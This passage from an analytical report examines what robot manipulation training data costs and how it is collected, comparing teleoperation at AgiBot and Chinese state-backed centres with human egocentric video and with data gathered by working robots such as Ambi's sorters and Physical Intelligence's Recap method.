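| Labour per usable hour | 265–416 yuan | 1,431–2,244 yuan |
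| Robot per usable hour | 473 yuan | 2,555 yuan |
| Total per usable hour | about 740–890 yuan | about 4,000–4,800 yuan |

Neither total includes annotation, quality inspection or the building.

Even at the busy station, a collector who records 200 clips in a 7.5-hour shift has two and a quarter minutes for each, of which fewer than 11 seconds end up in the dataset. Someone had to move the items to new positions after every take. A full-time collector who wears recording equipment instead of steering a robot told a Chinese reporter that he gets two to three usable hours a day, in a story relayed by the World Journal. That is three to five times the station's yield, and it is one reason why recording people directly is cheaper. Longer episodes might also raise the yield, since an operator who tidies for five minutes at a time has fewer scenes to reset.

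### Which yield to believe

The two results differ mostly because of utilisation, the share of available time in which the robots are collecting. The average robot produced less than a fifth as much as the one in the drinks shop. The newsletter attributes the gap to rebuilding scenes, breakdowns, missing staff and waiting between tasks. These causes are all plausible. Even 37 clips per calendar day is about twice what each robot in Google's RT-1 fleet recorded, but the average may also be too low.

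The newsletter's cost estimate assumes that the million clips were nearly everything the factory had recorded, which AgiBot has not confirmed. The executive may well have been giving only the size of the public dataset, AgiBot World, which Jwview, a Chinese financial news outlet that visited AgiBot, describes as the collection centre's million-item dataset. A company that trains its own models has good reasons to keep some recordings private, and the newsletter acknowledges that any private recordings would lower the real cost per hour.

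The nine-month collection period is also questionable. According to the paper's change log, AgiBot released the full dataset in March 2025, about six months after the factory opened. If the same clips were collected over six months, the yield would be higher, at about ten minutes per robot-day.

One press report suggests a much lower yield. In February 2025 a visitor heard that the factory was completing just over a thousand clips a day. At that rate, recording the dataset that AgiBot released a month later would have taken more than two and a half years, so the figure can't be the average unless the report's "clips" were much longer than trajectories.

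The formula makes it easy to see how much each assumption matters. All of these results are in yuan per usable hour:

| Changed assumption | Busy station | Factory average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 740–890 | 4,000–4,800 |
| The robot lasts five years | 550–700 | 3,000–3,800 |
| Every robot needs a second person | 1,000–1,300 | 5,400–7,000 |
| Clips last 30 seconds | 260–320 | 1,400–1,700 |
| The million clips took six months | unchanged | 2,700–3,200 |
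| AgiBot kept as many clips private as it released | unchanged | 2,000–2,400 |

The length of a clip matters most, and it is the one input AgiBot could settle in one sentence. If clips average 10.7 seconds, 740 yuan is close to a minimum, because no factory keeps every robot as busy as its best stations. The true average is probably between the two original results. Whatever the clip length, multiplying one good station's output by the number of stations, as the newsletter says projections for these factories do, will overstate a factory's output.

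At these rates, the operators and robots for all 2,976 hours of AgiBot World cost only 2.2 million to 14 million yuan, or roughly $300,000 to $2 million at 7 yuan to the dollar. The cost becomes large only at the volumes people in the industry say they need. An executive at another Chinese robot company told Lianhe Zaobao that a robot for complicated household work may need more than a million hours of data. A million hours would cost about $100 million to $700 million. The executive who runs AgiBot's data collection has estimated that general ability would take on the order of 100 million hours, but he also runs a data platform and benefits if people believe him.

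### What buyers pay

The going rate in China is 500 to 1,000 yuan (about $70 to $140) for an hour of data, according to the newsletter. To break even, a factory with one operator per robot needs about half an hour of usable data per robot-day at 1,000 yuan, or about an hour at 500 yuan. The drinks-shop station would cover its costs at 1,000 yuan but lose money at 500, and the average robot would lose money even at 1,000.

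Encord charges up to $1,000 an hour, about seven times the highest Chinese price. Wages explain much of the difference. Fortune (2024) reported that Tesla was offering $25.25 to $48 an hour to people who wore motion-capture suits to train its humanoid robot, roughly seven to sixteen times the Chinese wage. The cost of the robots probably explains little of the difference. A Y Combinator page for Sensei Robotics, a start-up that sells an alternative to teleoperation, says a teleoperation setup often costs more than $40,000, about the same as a Kuavo.

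With those wages, an eight-hour shift and a $40,000 robot that lasts three years, a robot-day costs $240 to $420. At 36 usable minutes a day, a usable hour costs $400 to $700, which would leave Encord some room for annotation, rent and profit. At 6.6 minutes, it would cost more than $2,000. This is only a rough check because the inputs come from different companies. But it suggests that a seller charging Encord's price needs a yield much closer to the busy AgiBot station's than to the company's average.

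One response is to hire operators where wages are lower. Tutor Intelligence, a company in Massachusetts, has a site with 100 robot arms that people in Mexico, the Philippines and Boston control remotely. Lower wages reduce the cost of an operator's time, but they don't reduce the amount of time needed or how long robots stand idle.

Prices may also rise as buyers become more demanding. According to United Daily News, a manager at a Shanghai data company told a Chinese news agency that customers who once just wanted data now want long tasks in real settings, with plenty of variety and more precise annotation. Each of these demands probably adds to the cost of a usable hour.

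### Public money

Chinese factories can sell below cost partly because the state pays for some of them. The Los Angeles Times counts more than 40 state-owned collection sites in China. Lianhe Zaobao reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, counted robot training grounds under all types of ownership and found more than 70 in use in August 2026 and more than 40 being built or planned. The Standard reports at least 30 data-collection facilities at the end of 2025. The last two counts may define a site differently, but the number is growing quickly.

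According to Leju's filing, data collection accounted for 44.94% of its Kuavo revenue in 2025, or about 80 million yuan. The buyers it names include municipal development companies and a state research institute. The newsletter concludes that selling robots to collection centres is safer than running one. Leju gets paid even if the robots stand idle, so the centre bears that risk.

If a city buys the robots and provides the building, the centre's operator has to cover little more than wages. At the busy station, wages come to 265 to 416 yuan per usable hour, so the centre can sell at 500 yuan and appear to make a profit, although the full cost is at least 740 yuan. At the factory average, wages alone are above 1,400 yuan per usable hour, so the centre loses money at that price even with free robots. No published accounts show how these centres set their prices, so it's impossible to say how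 much of the Chinese discount comes from subsidy and how much from cheap labour. Some of the labour costs less than the standard wage, since the Zhejiang site takes interns from vocational schools.

It is also hard to tell what the public is getting. An industry research firm cited by United Daily News says that the use and output of most centres are unclear and that it knows of no definite case of delivery at scale. Zhu Kai, who manages a large training centre in Beijing, told The Standard that Chinese companies shipped 23,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026 and that fewer than 5% of them could do practical work on a production line. He blames a shortage of good data, which is what his centre produces. Local governments may accept losses on data if a centre attracts robot companies to the area.

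A developer without such support should therefore not budget for commissioned data at Chinese market prices. Encord's price is probably a better guide to the full cost of teleoperation.

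## Recording people instead of robots

Prices like Encord's matter more the more data a robot needs, and Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) argues in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* that a general-purpose robot needs vastly more than a few thousand hours. Since then, several companies have collected hundreds of thousands of hours by recording people at work instead of robots. Recording is cheap, but preparing the footage for training can cost several times as much.

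### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg's estimate has three steps:

1. He converts the text and images used to train a large vision-language model into the time a person would need to read or view them, which is about 100,000 years.
2. The largest teleoperation dataset that anyone had reported contained about one year of recordings. Many robots and operators working in parallel had produced it in less than a year.
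3. At that rate, it would take 100,000 years to collect a robot dataset as large as ChatGPT's.

These seem to be years of 24-hour days, since a person reading 250 words a minute nonstop would read about 13 trillion words in 100,000 years, a plausible amount of training text for a recent language model. At 8,760 hours a year, the gap is about 876 million hours. Collecting that many hours by teleoperation would cost more than $60 billion at the lowest Chinese price and almost $900 billion at Encord's highest.

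The third step is the weakest, because it assumes collection never speeds up. In The Robot Report's interview *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg says eight hours of teleoperation gives just eight more hours of data. In practice it gives much less, since AgiBot kept only about 36 minutes of data per shift from even the busy station at its factory. But a company can hire more operators, so one person's yield doesn't determine how long the whole effort takes.

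It's also unclear why a robot should need as many hours of demonstrations as a chatbot needs hours of reading. Goldberg expects it to need more, because he thinks physical skills are harder to learn. However, the same conversion gives a much lower target when based on an older language model. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 1,700 years to read, and it could already pick up many tasks from a few examples. An hour of video also carries far more raw information than an hour of reading, though much of it is repetitive.

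### Whether data is enough

*Science Robotics*, the journal that published Goldberg's editorial, also ran a debate between roboticists on whether data will solve robotics. Goldberg told The Robot Report that the opposing camp thinks a robot with enough data can do without the physics, mathematics and models of its surroundings that engineers traditionally build in. The history of AI supports their view, since systems that learn from data have overtaken hand-designed ones in language, speech recognition and vision.

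Goldberg accepts that this will eventually happen in robotics too, but he disagrees about when, and doubts that humanoid robots will work as surgeons or butlers within ten years. In the meantime, he would use traditional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, so they can collect data while they work.

Some people who believe in data hope to generate it in simulation. Goldberg agrees that this works for walking and backflips, but he considers it unreliable for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in 2026 that practically every humanoid robot company uses simulation to teach its robots to walk, but that most of the experts its reporter interviewed were less hopeful about using it for handling objects.

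One of its examples is a 2017 experiment in which researchers tried to teach a simulated robot to hammer a nail. When they rewarded only complete success, the robot never learned. When they also rewarded partial progress, it learned in 50 hours of training. With 25 human demonstrations, it needed about six hours and used a better technique.

More recently, a team at the Allen Institute for AI generated 5,704 hours of simulated attempts in 94,200 different settings. A model trained on this data could make a real robot put an apple on a plate. But the team tested only rigid and jointed objects, and left cloth, rope, food and tight-fitting parts for later work.

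The other cheap source is video already online. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, according to Goldberg, but software can't yet recover precise finger movements from a flat image, and he doesn't expect that to change soon. Companies have partly avoided the problem by paying people to record new video with better-placed cameras, often with sensors that measure the hands directly.

### What each device records

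*Take Ten-Thousand*, an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, cites Jackson Guo, a robotics researcher in Beijing, who said that operators often suffered fatigue and joint pain from hours of slow, repetitive teleoperation. With egocentric video, a worker needs only a phone or a small camera on a head strap. The camera records roughly what the worker sees, but software has to estimate where the fingers are, and the video doesn't show them when an object is in the way.

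A better headset can track the hands during recording. *EgoDex* (Hoque, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used Apple's Vision Pro to record 829 hours of people doing 194 tabletop tasks, such as tying shoelaces. The headset uses several calibrated cameras to track every joint of each hand in three dimensions, but it can't measure how hard the person is squeezing.

Another approach is to make the person's hand more like the robot's. The Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI), introduced in 2024, is a handheld gripper with a camera. A robot with the same gripper can try to follow the recorded path, although it must work out how to move its own arm. The method has become popular in China, where the job advertisements The Standard found were for "Universal Manipulation Interface data collectors". The American robotics company Generalist uses wearable pincers it calls "data hands", according to the news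 report *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*.

Sensor gloves can record force, but they make behaviour somewhat less natural. Ginger River Review's *The People Teaching China's Robots to Work*, translated from Tencent News, follows a reporter who took a temporary job as a collector. Electrodes on the reporter's fingers and forearm recorded pressure and muscle activity. The reporter had to copy 15 sets of movements from videos. In one, which the article points out is not how anyone squeezes toothpaste, the reporter had to pick up a tube with three fingers, tilt it to 45 degrees, press moderately and put it back, 240 times in a day.

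| Method | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | The robot's own joint movements and camera images | Natural speed, because the operator can't feel the object and sees it poorly |
| Head camera | The scene from the worker's viewpoint | Force, exact joint positions and anything the hands hide |
| Headset with hand tracking | The scene and the position of each hand joint | Force |
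| Handheld gripper | The gripper's path and the view from it | Movement of individual fingers |
| Sensor glove | Finger movements or pressure, depending on the sensors | The scene, unless the worker also wears a camera |

Every method except teleoperation leaves an embodiment gap, so developers must translate human movement into robot movement.

### How much people have recorded

In November 2025, Generalist announced in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* that it had trained a model on 270,000 hours of manipulation data and was adding more than 10,000 hours a week. By April 2026, when it released the successor, GEN-1, Generalist claimed more than 500,000 hours, which fits the earlier rate. The first announcement mentions both robots and other collection devices, but the second states that the base models for GEN-0 and GEN-1 were trained on data from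 wearable devices on people, with no robot data.

Other companies sell recordings. The Californian company Micro1 has about 4,000 people in 71 countries filming themselves as they cook, clean, garden and look after pets, according to Yang's 2026 CNN article *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*. They send in more than 160,000 hours a month, or about 40 hours each. The Shanghai start-up Maniformer says it has passed one million hours, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's Maniformer Surpasses 1 Million Hours of Physical AI Data*.

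Some large collections are public. Build AI's *Egocentric-100K* contains 100,405 hours of factory work. In November 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA released 100,000 hours of Human-1M, which combines first-person video with head and hand tracking and written descriptions. The company is keeping another 900,000 hours private, according to *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026), a blog post based on NVIDIA's announcement on X.

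| Collection | Hours | Years of continuous recording |
|---|---|---|
| ABC-130K (teleoperation) | 3,553 | 0.4 |
| Human-1M, public part | 100,000 | 11 |
| Egocentric-100K | 100,405 | 11 |
| GEN-0 | 270,000 | 31 |
| GEN-1 | over 500,000 | over 57 |
| Human-1M, all of it | 1,000,000 | 114 |
| Maniformer | over 1,000,000 | over 114 |
| Micro1 | over 160,000 a month | over 18 a month |

At Micro1's rate, collecting 100,000 years of recordings would take about 460 years, but more people could do it faster. Lianhe Zaobao reports that *Beijing Daily* estimates China has more than a million people available to collect robot data. If a million people each recorded the ten hours a week that Micro1 asks for, they would produce 100,000 years of footage in about 20 months. Nobody has hired them all, and buyers would reject some of their work, but there are enough people to make the recordings.

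Most of the totals come from companies that benefit from reporting large numbers, and it's hard to know how much of the data is usable. An executive at a Chinese robot company told Lianhe Zaobao that, by industry estimates, China has only 500,000 hours of usable real-world interaction data that complies with regulations. That is half of what Maniformer alone claims. Either the estimate uses a stricter definition or much of Maniformer's data doesn't qualify.

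A more basic problem is that Goldberg counted recordings that pair video with a robot's motion commands, which the human recordings lack. By his definition, the largest open dataset is still under half a year. How useful the other 100-odd years are depends on how well robots can learn from recordings of people.

### EgoScale

The most detailed public test comes from NVIDIA and two universities. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, trained a model to control a two-armed robot whose hands have 22 movable joints each. They did it in three stages:

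1. The model trained on 20,854 hours of egocentric video, mostly of people in ordinary homes, shops and workshops. Software estimated the positions of 21 points on each hand and converted them into wrist movements and joint angles for the robot's hand. The model learned to predict these movements from the video and a written instruction.
2. It then trained on 344 tabletop tasks that both people and the robot had done, with the same cameras in the same positions. This stage used about 50 hours of human data and four hours of teleoperation.
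3. Finally, it trained on teleoperated demonstrations of the task the researchers wanted to test. They recorded 100 for each task, except for rolling up a shirt, which needed only 20.

The five test tasks included separating one card from a deck and moving liquid between tubes with a syringe. The full recipe raised the average success rate by 54% over a model that skipped the first two stages. The video alone also helped, and on most tasks it helped more than the matched recordings alone.

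To see how the amount of video affected performance, Zheng and colleagues left out the second stage and varied the first from 1,000 to 20,000 hours. The robot's average score, which gives partial credit for unfinished tasks, rose from 0.30 to 0.71. The model's error in predicting human hand movements also fell steadily, and they fitted it with the equation

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln(D),

where L is the error and D is the number of hours. As printed, this gives a negative error at 20,000 hours, which is impossible for an average of squared errors. Perhaps D is in thousands of hours. With any units, though, each doubling of the data lowers the error by the same amount, so each improvement takes twice as many additional hours as the one before. Zheng and colleagues say they found no evidence of diminishing returns, but this is true only per doubling. An extra hour of video is worth much less at 20,000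 hours than at 1,000.

The score rose by about 0.095 per doubling. If that continued, the robot would reach a perfect score at roughly 170,000 hours, less than several companies already have. The real number is probably higher, because progress on a test usually slows as scores approach the maximum. A perfect score would also cover only five tabletop tasks for which the robot had seen demonstrations, far short of general-purpose housework.

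In another test of how far human data can replace robot data, the researchers gave the model one teleoperated demonstration of folding a shirt and 100 demonstrations by people, recorded with matching cameras. It succeeded 88% of the time. It succeeded 55% of the time at unscrewing water bottles, with one robot demonstration for each of three bottles. Models trained without the large video collection failed at both tasks, as did models trained without the matched recordings.

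The robot still needed robot data, but only four hours of teleoperation in the second stage, which would cost $4,000 at $1,000 an hour. Each new kind of robot needs some recordings of its own. When Zheng and colleagues switched to a smaller humanoid with three-fingered hands, they added recordings from that robot to the second stage. This is still a small expense compared with 20,000 hours of any kind of data.

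When the researchers trained the model only on wrist movements, leaving out finger movements, it did badly on every task. It often gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too early. Footage in which the hands are out of view is therefore probably of little use for this purpose, however cheap it is.

The tests were small, with 20 attempts per method on most tasks, and the robot's base and torso stayed fixed. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) rightly adds that the final results don't show what human video can do alone. Alan Fern, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, told Rest of World that the idea of using such data to prepare robots for arbitrary places is "just very unproven".

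NVIDIA has used the same training order elsewhere. The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training* describes a model that predicts what a robot's camera will see after a given movement. The model learned first from 44,000 hours of human video and then from recordings of the particular robot. NVIDIA says its GR00T 1.7, which controls robots, learned from about 32,000 hours of real robot and human recordings and about 8,000 hours of simulation.

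### Generalist's claims

Generalist has used far more data and reports much better results, but it ran the tests itself and sells the models. In the GEN-0 announcement, Generalist goes as far as to say that robotics is no longer limited by data. It bases this on a power law of the kind that AgiBot's researchers reported,

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α,

where L is the error in predicting the next movement on a new task, D is the amount of general training data, and D_c and α are constants that the company fits for each task. The company reports that more data helped on all 16 sets of tasks it tried, and that success rates on real robots rose too.

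More data helped only when the model was large enough. According to Generalist, a model with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early, while one with 7 billion kept learning. RT-1-X had a similar problem with the pooled laboratory data.

The company also concludes that quality and variety matter more than volume, but its published evidence for this is fairly thin. It trained models on eight datasets from different suppliers and collection methods. On tasks that need dexterity, the worst model's prediction error was only about 5% higher than the best model's. Small differences in this error may matter a lot on a real robot, but the comparison doesn't vary the amount of data, so it can't show whether quality and variety matter more than volume.

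For GEN-1, Generalist gives success rates on three tasks:

| Task | No general training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding a box | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing a phone | 42% | 62% | 99% |

Each GEN-1 result took about an hour of robot data. If this is correct, that is far less than RT-1 needed, for which Google's operators spent 17 months recording demonstrations. But the improvement from GEN-0 to GEN-1 doesn't measure the value of extra human data, because the company also changed the training method and let robots practise by reinforcement learning. The first two columns are a better guide, because the main difference between them is the general training.

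GEN-1 also folded 86 T-shirts in a row. Alexander Verl, who chairs research at the International Federation of Robotics, told Yang that robots usually fold T-shirts successfully only 70% to 80% of the time, which is too unreliable to sell. Both claims could be true if Generalist is well ahead of its competitors, and an outside test would settle whether it is. The company acknowledges that it hasn't reached 99% on some tasks it has tried, and that others would have to be faster or even more reliable.

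By August 2026 the amount of new data per task had fallen further. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports that a model shown one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training, succeeded 59% of the time across ten tasks. A person could record the demonstration with a pair of handheld grippers. With five minutes of data and a little training, the average rose to 83%. These were simple actions such as opening a jar or unzipping a pouch, and the model's memory covers only the last 30 seconds. Generalist hasn't shown that so little data is enough to teach jobs that last an hour.

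### What a usable hour costs

Recording people is cheap. Companies pay collectors $5 to $20 an hour depending on the region, according to Yang, and the only other cost is a camera. Workers who film their ordinary jobs may get less. In The Business Times' *Why the robot data gold rush is on borrowed time*, a Jakarta company says that someone who records five to six hours a day can earn up to $187 a month on top of a salary, which is roughly $1.50 an hour assuming 22 working days a month.

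Competition has made raw footage cheaper still. Manish Agarwal, whose company Humyn Labs collects and prepares such data in Bengaluru, told The Business Times that the price had dropped within a year from $6–10 an hour to $2–3. He expects raw footage to be a worthless commodity within 9 to 12 months. Agarwal has a reason to play down raw footage, since he would rather sell prepared data, but the price drop is plausible because anyone with a phone and a head strap can compete.

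Ravi Rajalingam, who founded the data company Objectways, told Yang that only about half of the footage his contractors submit is usable. Albert Causo, who runs Hand Plus Robotics in Singapore, told The Business Times that five minutes or less of each hour is usable. His standard is stricter because he thinks vision mostly shows a robot where an object is, how to approach it and whether the task is finished, and that learning to handle the object takes touch.

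Someone then has to cut, label and anonymise the footage, and convert it into a format that a model can use. An unnamed industry expert told ChinaTalk that this costs 500 to 700 yuan an hour, compared with about 100 yuan to capture the footage, as EconoTimes reports. Together with the estimates of waste, these figures give the following totals:

| Share of footage kept | Yuan per usable hour |
|---|---|
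| All of it | 600–800 |
| Half, with the bad half thrown out before processing | 700–900 |
| Half, with the bad half thrown out after processing | 1,200–1,600 |
| Five minutes per hour, with the rest thrown out before processing | 1,700–1,900 |

An hour of teleoperation at AgiBot's busy station cost about 740 to 890 yuan before annotation and inspection. If the expert is right, carefully prepared human video may not be cheaper, even though the raw footage costs almost nothing.

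This is one person's estimate for footage made to a customer's order. Zheng and colleagues processed their video with existing software and accepted that the hand positions would be noisy. Their cost is mostly computing and is presumably far below 500 yuan an hour. Human recordings are therefore much cheaper than teleoperation only when a developer can use rough, automatically labeled data. The EgoScale results suggest that such data works for general training, with a small amount of carefully measured data added afterwards.

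At $2 to $3 an hour, raw footage on the scale Goldberg had in mind, 876 million hours, would cost about $2 billion to $3 billion. At 600 to 800 yuan an hour, it would cost $75 billion to $100 billion, more than the same amount of teleoperation would cost at the lowest Chinese price.

Suppliers also have trouble spreading their costs over several customers. According to EconoTimes, buyers may specify the lighting, background and movements they want, and then demand exclusive rights. A manager at a collection site near Guangzhou told Lianhe Zaobao that a client may also ask for 10 to 20 hours of one scene, so the collectors tidy a room, mess it up and tidy it again. More of the same footage eventually adds little. Michael Cho, whose company Frodobots makes cameras for this work, told The Business Times that there may be nothing new to record on an assembly line after a few days.

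Buyers' requirements are already changing. Some now ask for gloves, wrist cameras and depth sensors, which cost more than a phone on a strap and are harder to distribute to thousands of people. Puneet Jindal, co-founder of the data company Labellerr AI, told Yang that even robotics laboratories don't know what data they will need in 12 months. He expects demand for human recordings to last about three years, but thinks better simulation, or software that turns ordinary YouTube videos into first-person ones, could eventually replace these recordings.

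## Robots that collect data while doing paid work

Developers pay for every hour of teleoperation or human video, but when a robot works in a warehouse, the customer pays for its time and the recordings cost the robot's maker little extra. If the recordings improve the robots enough that the maker sells more of them, and those robots record more data in turn, the maker has a data flywheel. Construction Physics expects working robots to become the largest source of robot training data eventually, but few companies have started a flywheel.

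### The starting problem

Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, described a chicken-and-egg problem to Understanding AI. A robot has to be useful before it can gather data at work, and making it useful probably takes a lot of data.

Existing factory robots supply little training data. According to Goldberg, thousands of them work around the clock, but companies save little of the data, partly because a welding robot makes the same movements all day. He suggests starting with a job in which the objects vary but the task and surroundings hardly change. Engineers can make a robot good enough for one such job without an enormous dataset, then extend it to similar jobs as data comes in. He cites Waymo's driverless taxis and the parcel-sorting machines of Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, as examples of robots that already improve using data from their paid work.

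### Ambi's parcel sorters

Ambi's machines pick up parcels with suction cups and sort them for companies that ship online orders. The company trained its first grasping models in simulation, so it didn't need thousands of real grasps before it had a product. Conventional software does the parts that engineers know how to calculate, such as the joint angles that put the gripper at a given point. Engineers can test or replace one part of the system without retraining the rest. The machines still drop a parcel a few times an hour, and a person then helps.

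Goldberg says the machines collected 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million parcels. *PRIME-1* (Satish, Mahler and Goldberg) reports a matching figure of 200,000 hours of operation up to January 2025, or about seven seconds per parcel. That many hours of teleoperation would cost $14 million to $28 million at Chinese market prices, and $200 million at Encord's highest price. But Ambi's data isn't equivalent to teleoperation data, because it mostly records a robot's own attempts, with no person demonstrating how to do better.

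PRIME-1 is the model that Ambi trained on this data. It first learned to reconstruct what one camera sees from what another camera sees, using 10 million pairs of images from working machines, which needed no human labels. The team then fine-tuned it for two tasks and compared it with models already in use:

- At judging distance from a pair of images, it made 19% less error than a model that had been in use for more than six months.
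- At predicting whether a suction grip would hold, it made 16% less error than a model that had been in use for three months.

These are the company's own claims. They are about predictions on test images, so they don't show how many fewer parcels a machine would drop.

When Satish and colleagues replaced Ambi's images with public ones in the first stage of training, the error in judging distance was 23% higher. Adding more of Ambi's own data kept reducing the error, but the cost of computing had limited them to about a tenth of what they had, so Ambi was no longer short of data for this narrow job.

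A year later, Ambi Robotics (2026) claimed more than 250,000 hours and 150 million parcels. The extra 50,000 hours took about 13 months, which is no faster than the average over the previous four years. Since a data flywheel should speed up, this is weak evidence that Ambi's hasn't. It is weak because the figures are rounded and the number of parcels grew faster than the hours. Ambi has also begun licensing its software for other makers' warehouse robots, and SiliconANGLE (2026) expects this to bring in more data.

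Food packing is another job where the objects vary more than the task. Chef Robotics (2026) says its robots have made more than 104 million servings for food companies. It recently extended the robots to baked goods, building on models that could already pick up single pieces of food.

### Practice and corrections at Physical Intelligence

Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, wants to build one general model that can control many kinds of robot. The company says in its blog post *π∗0.6* (2025) that demonstrations alone can fairly easily get a robot to succeed half the time, but rarely every time, which it attributes to compounding errors. To address this, its Recap method has the robot practise and people correct it.

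The accompanying paper, by Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), describes the procedure:

1. The team trains a model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots, then fine-tunes it on demonstrations of one task.
2. The robot attempts the task. During some attempts, an operator watches and takes over when something goes wrong, as in DAgger. People judge whether each attempt succeeded.
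3. A second model, called the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain until the robot finishes.
4. A program uses these predictions to label each action as good or bad. It always labels human corrections as good.
5. The main model trains on everything, including the bad actions, with the labels attached. When the robot goes back to work, the team asks the model for good actions only.

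The team can then repeat the process from the second step. To label an action, the program checks whether the robot made more progress than expected. Write V for minus the predicted number of steps remaining, with a large penalty for likely failure. Leaving aside a rescaling of the numbers, the advantage of an action at step t, measured over the next N steps, is

A = V(t + N) − V(t) − N.

The action counts as good if A is above a threshold chosen for the task. Suppose the value function predicts 300 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 230. The robot has made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50, so A is 20. If it predicts 290 instead, A is −40.

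A value function helps find mistakes that cause trouble only later. For example, a robot may pick up the handled filter of an espresso machine at a bad angle and then be unable to insert it. A good value function predicts more remaining steps as soon as the robot takes the bad grip, so the model can learn to change the grip instead of the insertion.

The same idea might help with long projects, because a value function could estimate an agent's progress every day instead of once at the end. But it would first need enough finished projects to learn from, and 600 attempts at a month-long project would total 50 years of work, even if agents ran many of them in parallel.

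### What practice added

Amin and colleagues tested the method on laundry, coffee and cardboard boxes. They measured success rates and throughput (successful completions per hour). The gains below are relative to the same model before it practised.

| Task | Time limit | Gain from practice |
|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 seconds | Throughput rose by 50% |
| Fold varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 seconds | Throughput more than doubled and failures fell by about half |
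| Make a double espresso | 200 seconds | Throughput more than doubled and failures fell by about half |
| Fold, label and stack a box | 600 seconds | Throughput doubled |

Final success rates were above 90% on every task except the varied laundry, although the robots sometimes failed to place a finished box on the stack.

The amount of practice was modest. For T-shirts and shorts, robots made 300 attempts in each of two rounds, with no corrections. If none ran past the time limit, this took at most 33 robot-hours. Box-building took 600 unaided attempts and 360 corrected ones per round, or at most 320 robot-hours in total. Box-building throughput fell after the first round, then improved.

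These numbers are small compared with the tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations that came first. Practice made the robots more reliable, but only after someone had paid for demonstrations that taught them the basics. People still had to judge the attempts, reset the scene and make corrections.

Robots trained on the same laundry data with two established methods of learning from reward had far lower throughput than robots trained with Recap. A company could therefore log a lot of its robots' work and gain little from it without a good way to learn from the failures.

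### The chocolate factory and later customers

Physical Intelligence took its box-building robot to a chocolate factory near its offices. The company says the robot assembled and labelled 59 boxes there without interruption. At the test's limit of ten minutes a box, this would be less than ten hours of work. Construction Physics calls the trial a "proto-flywheel" because the robot does real work and the company uses the data to improve its model. A run this short shows that the robot can do the job for a while, but it can't show that the data is worth the cost of putting the robot there.

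Two customers have since provided better evidence, in accounts published by Physical Intelligence (2026). Weave, whose robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, compared versions of the same model trained with and without Weave's data in the general training stage. Including the data reduced repeated missed grasps by 42% and interventions by remote staff by 50%. Ultra, which packs online orders, packed more items per hour when the model's general training included Ultra's data.

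One of Ultra's robots worked a full shift with 96.4% autonomy. When its robots get stuck, people step in, and the interventions provide data for the next model. The companies reported these results themselves, and Weave doesn't separate the data its robots recorded during paid work from any demonstrations it made specifically for training. The results still suggest that a customer's data can improve the model the customer uses.

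The method is also used outside Physical Intelligence. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts Recap to humanoid robots in shops, where an operator intervenes only when the robot is failing.

In October 2026, Physical Intelligence began letting other companies upload data and fine-tune its models through an online service. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) shows its models running machines as different as a robot in a kitchen and a wheel loader at a site in Utah. The company found that its partners improved their robots in much the same way. They collected demonstrations, trained a model, tested it and used the failures to decide what to record next. One partner, Almond, got a robot to smooth the edges of metal parts after four days of this process.

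A developer still needs demonstrations first, but testing then gives some guidance on which ones to buy next. This guidance should help, since the human experts in the Re-Mix study chose dataset weights poorly.

### Why working robots repeat themselves

A robot that assembles chocolate boxes full time could record about 2,000 hours in a year, nearly six times as much as the whole DROID dataset. But DROID covers 564 scenes, while the factory robot would record one task in one room, so its data would grow much faster in hours than in variety. The tests on RT-1 and DROID both suggest that a model learns less from such data than from the same amount collected in many places.

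Ambi is close to the best case for getting varied data from a single task, because parcels can all look different, though its 200,000 hours of data mostly show suction cups moving packages. The test in which Ambi's own images beat public ones is good for Ambi, but it also suggests that data from one setting may be a poor substitute for data from another.

Each additional hour of the same kind of data also improves the model less, as the EgoScale results showed. At 50,000 hours a year, Ambi could double its data from 50,000 hours to 100,000 in one year, but doubling it from 200,000 to 400,000 would take four years, so the fleet has to keep growing for the model to improve at a steady pace.

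Variety could instead come from having many customers. Each robot would still repeat its own job, but a company that collected data from laundromats, kitchens and building sites would get far more variety than any one of them could provide. Physical Intelligence is well placed to try this if its customers let it train on their data.

Its later model, π0.7, gives some reason for optimism. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, this single general model matched the separately trained laundry, espresso and box models. It also succeeded 80% of the time at folding T-shirts with an industrial robot for which the company had no folding data. The Decoder is more doubtful about a test in which a robot loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer. The model failed without step-by-step coaching, and the task may have been less new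 than it looked because the training data included a similar action from DROID.

### Simulation

A simulated robot doesn't need an operator or a customer. The company Figure taught its humanoid robot to walk by having a virtual copy try millions of times, and the resulting model then worked on the real robot. Figure says it can produce years of simulated experience in a few hours.

Engineers understand the physics of walking well enough to simulate it. When they don't know a value exactly, such as how slippery a floor is, they vary it at random during training so that the range includes the real value. Handling objects leaves much less room for error.

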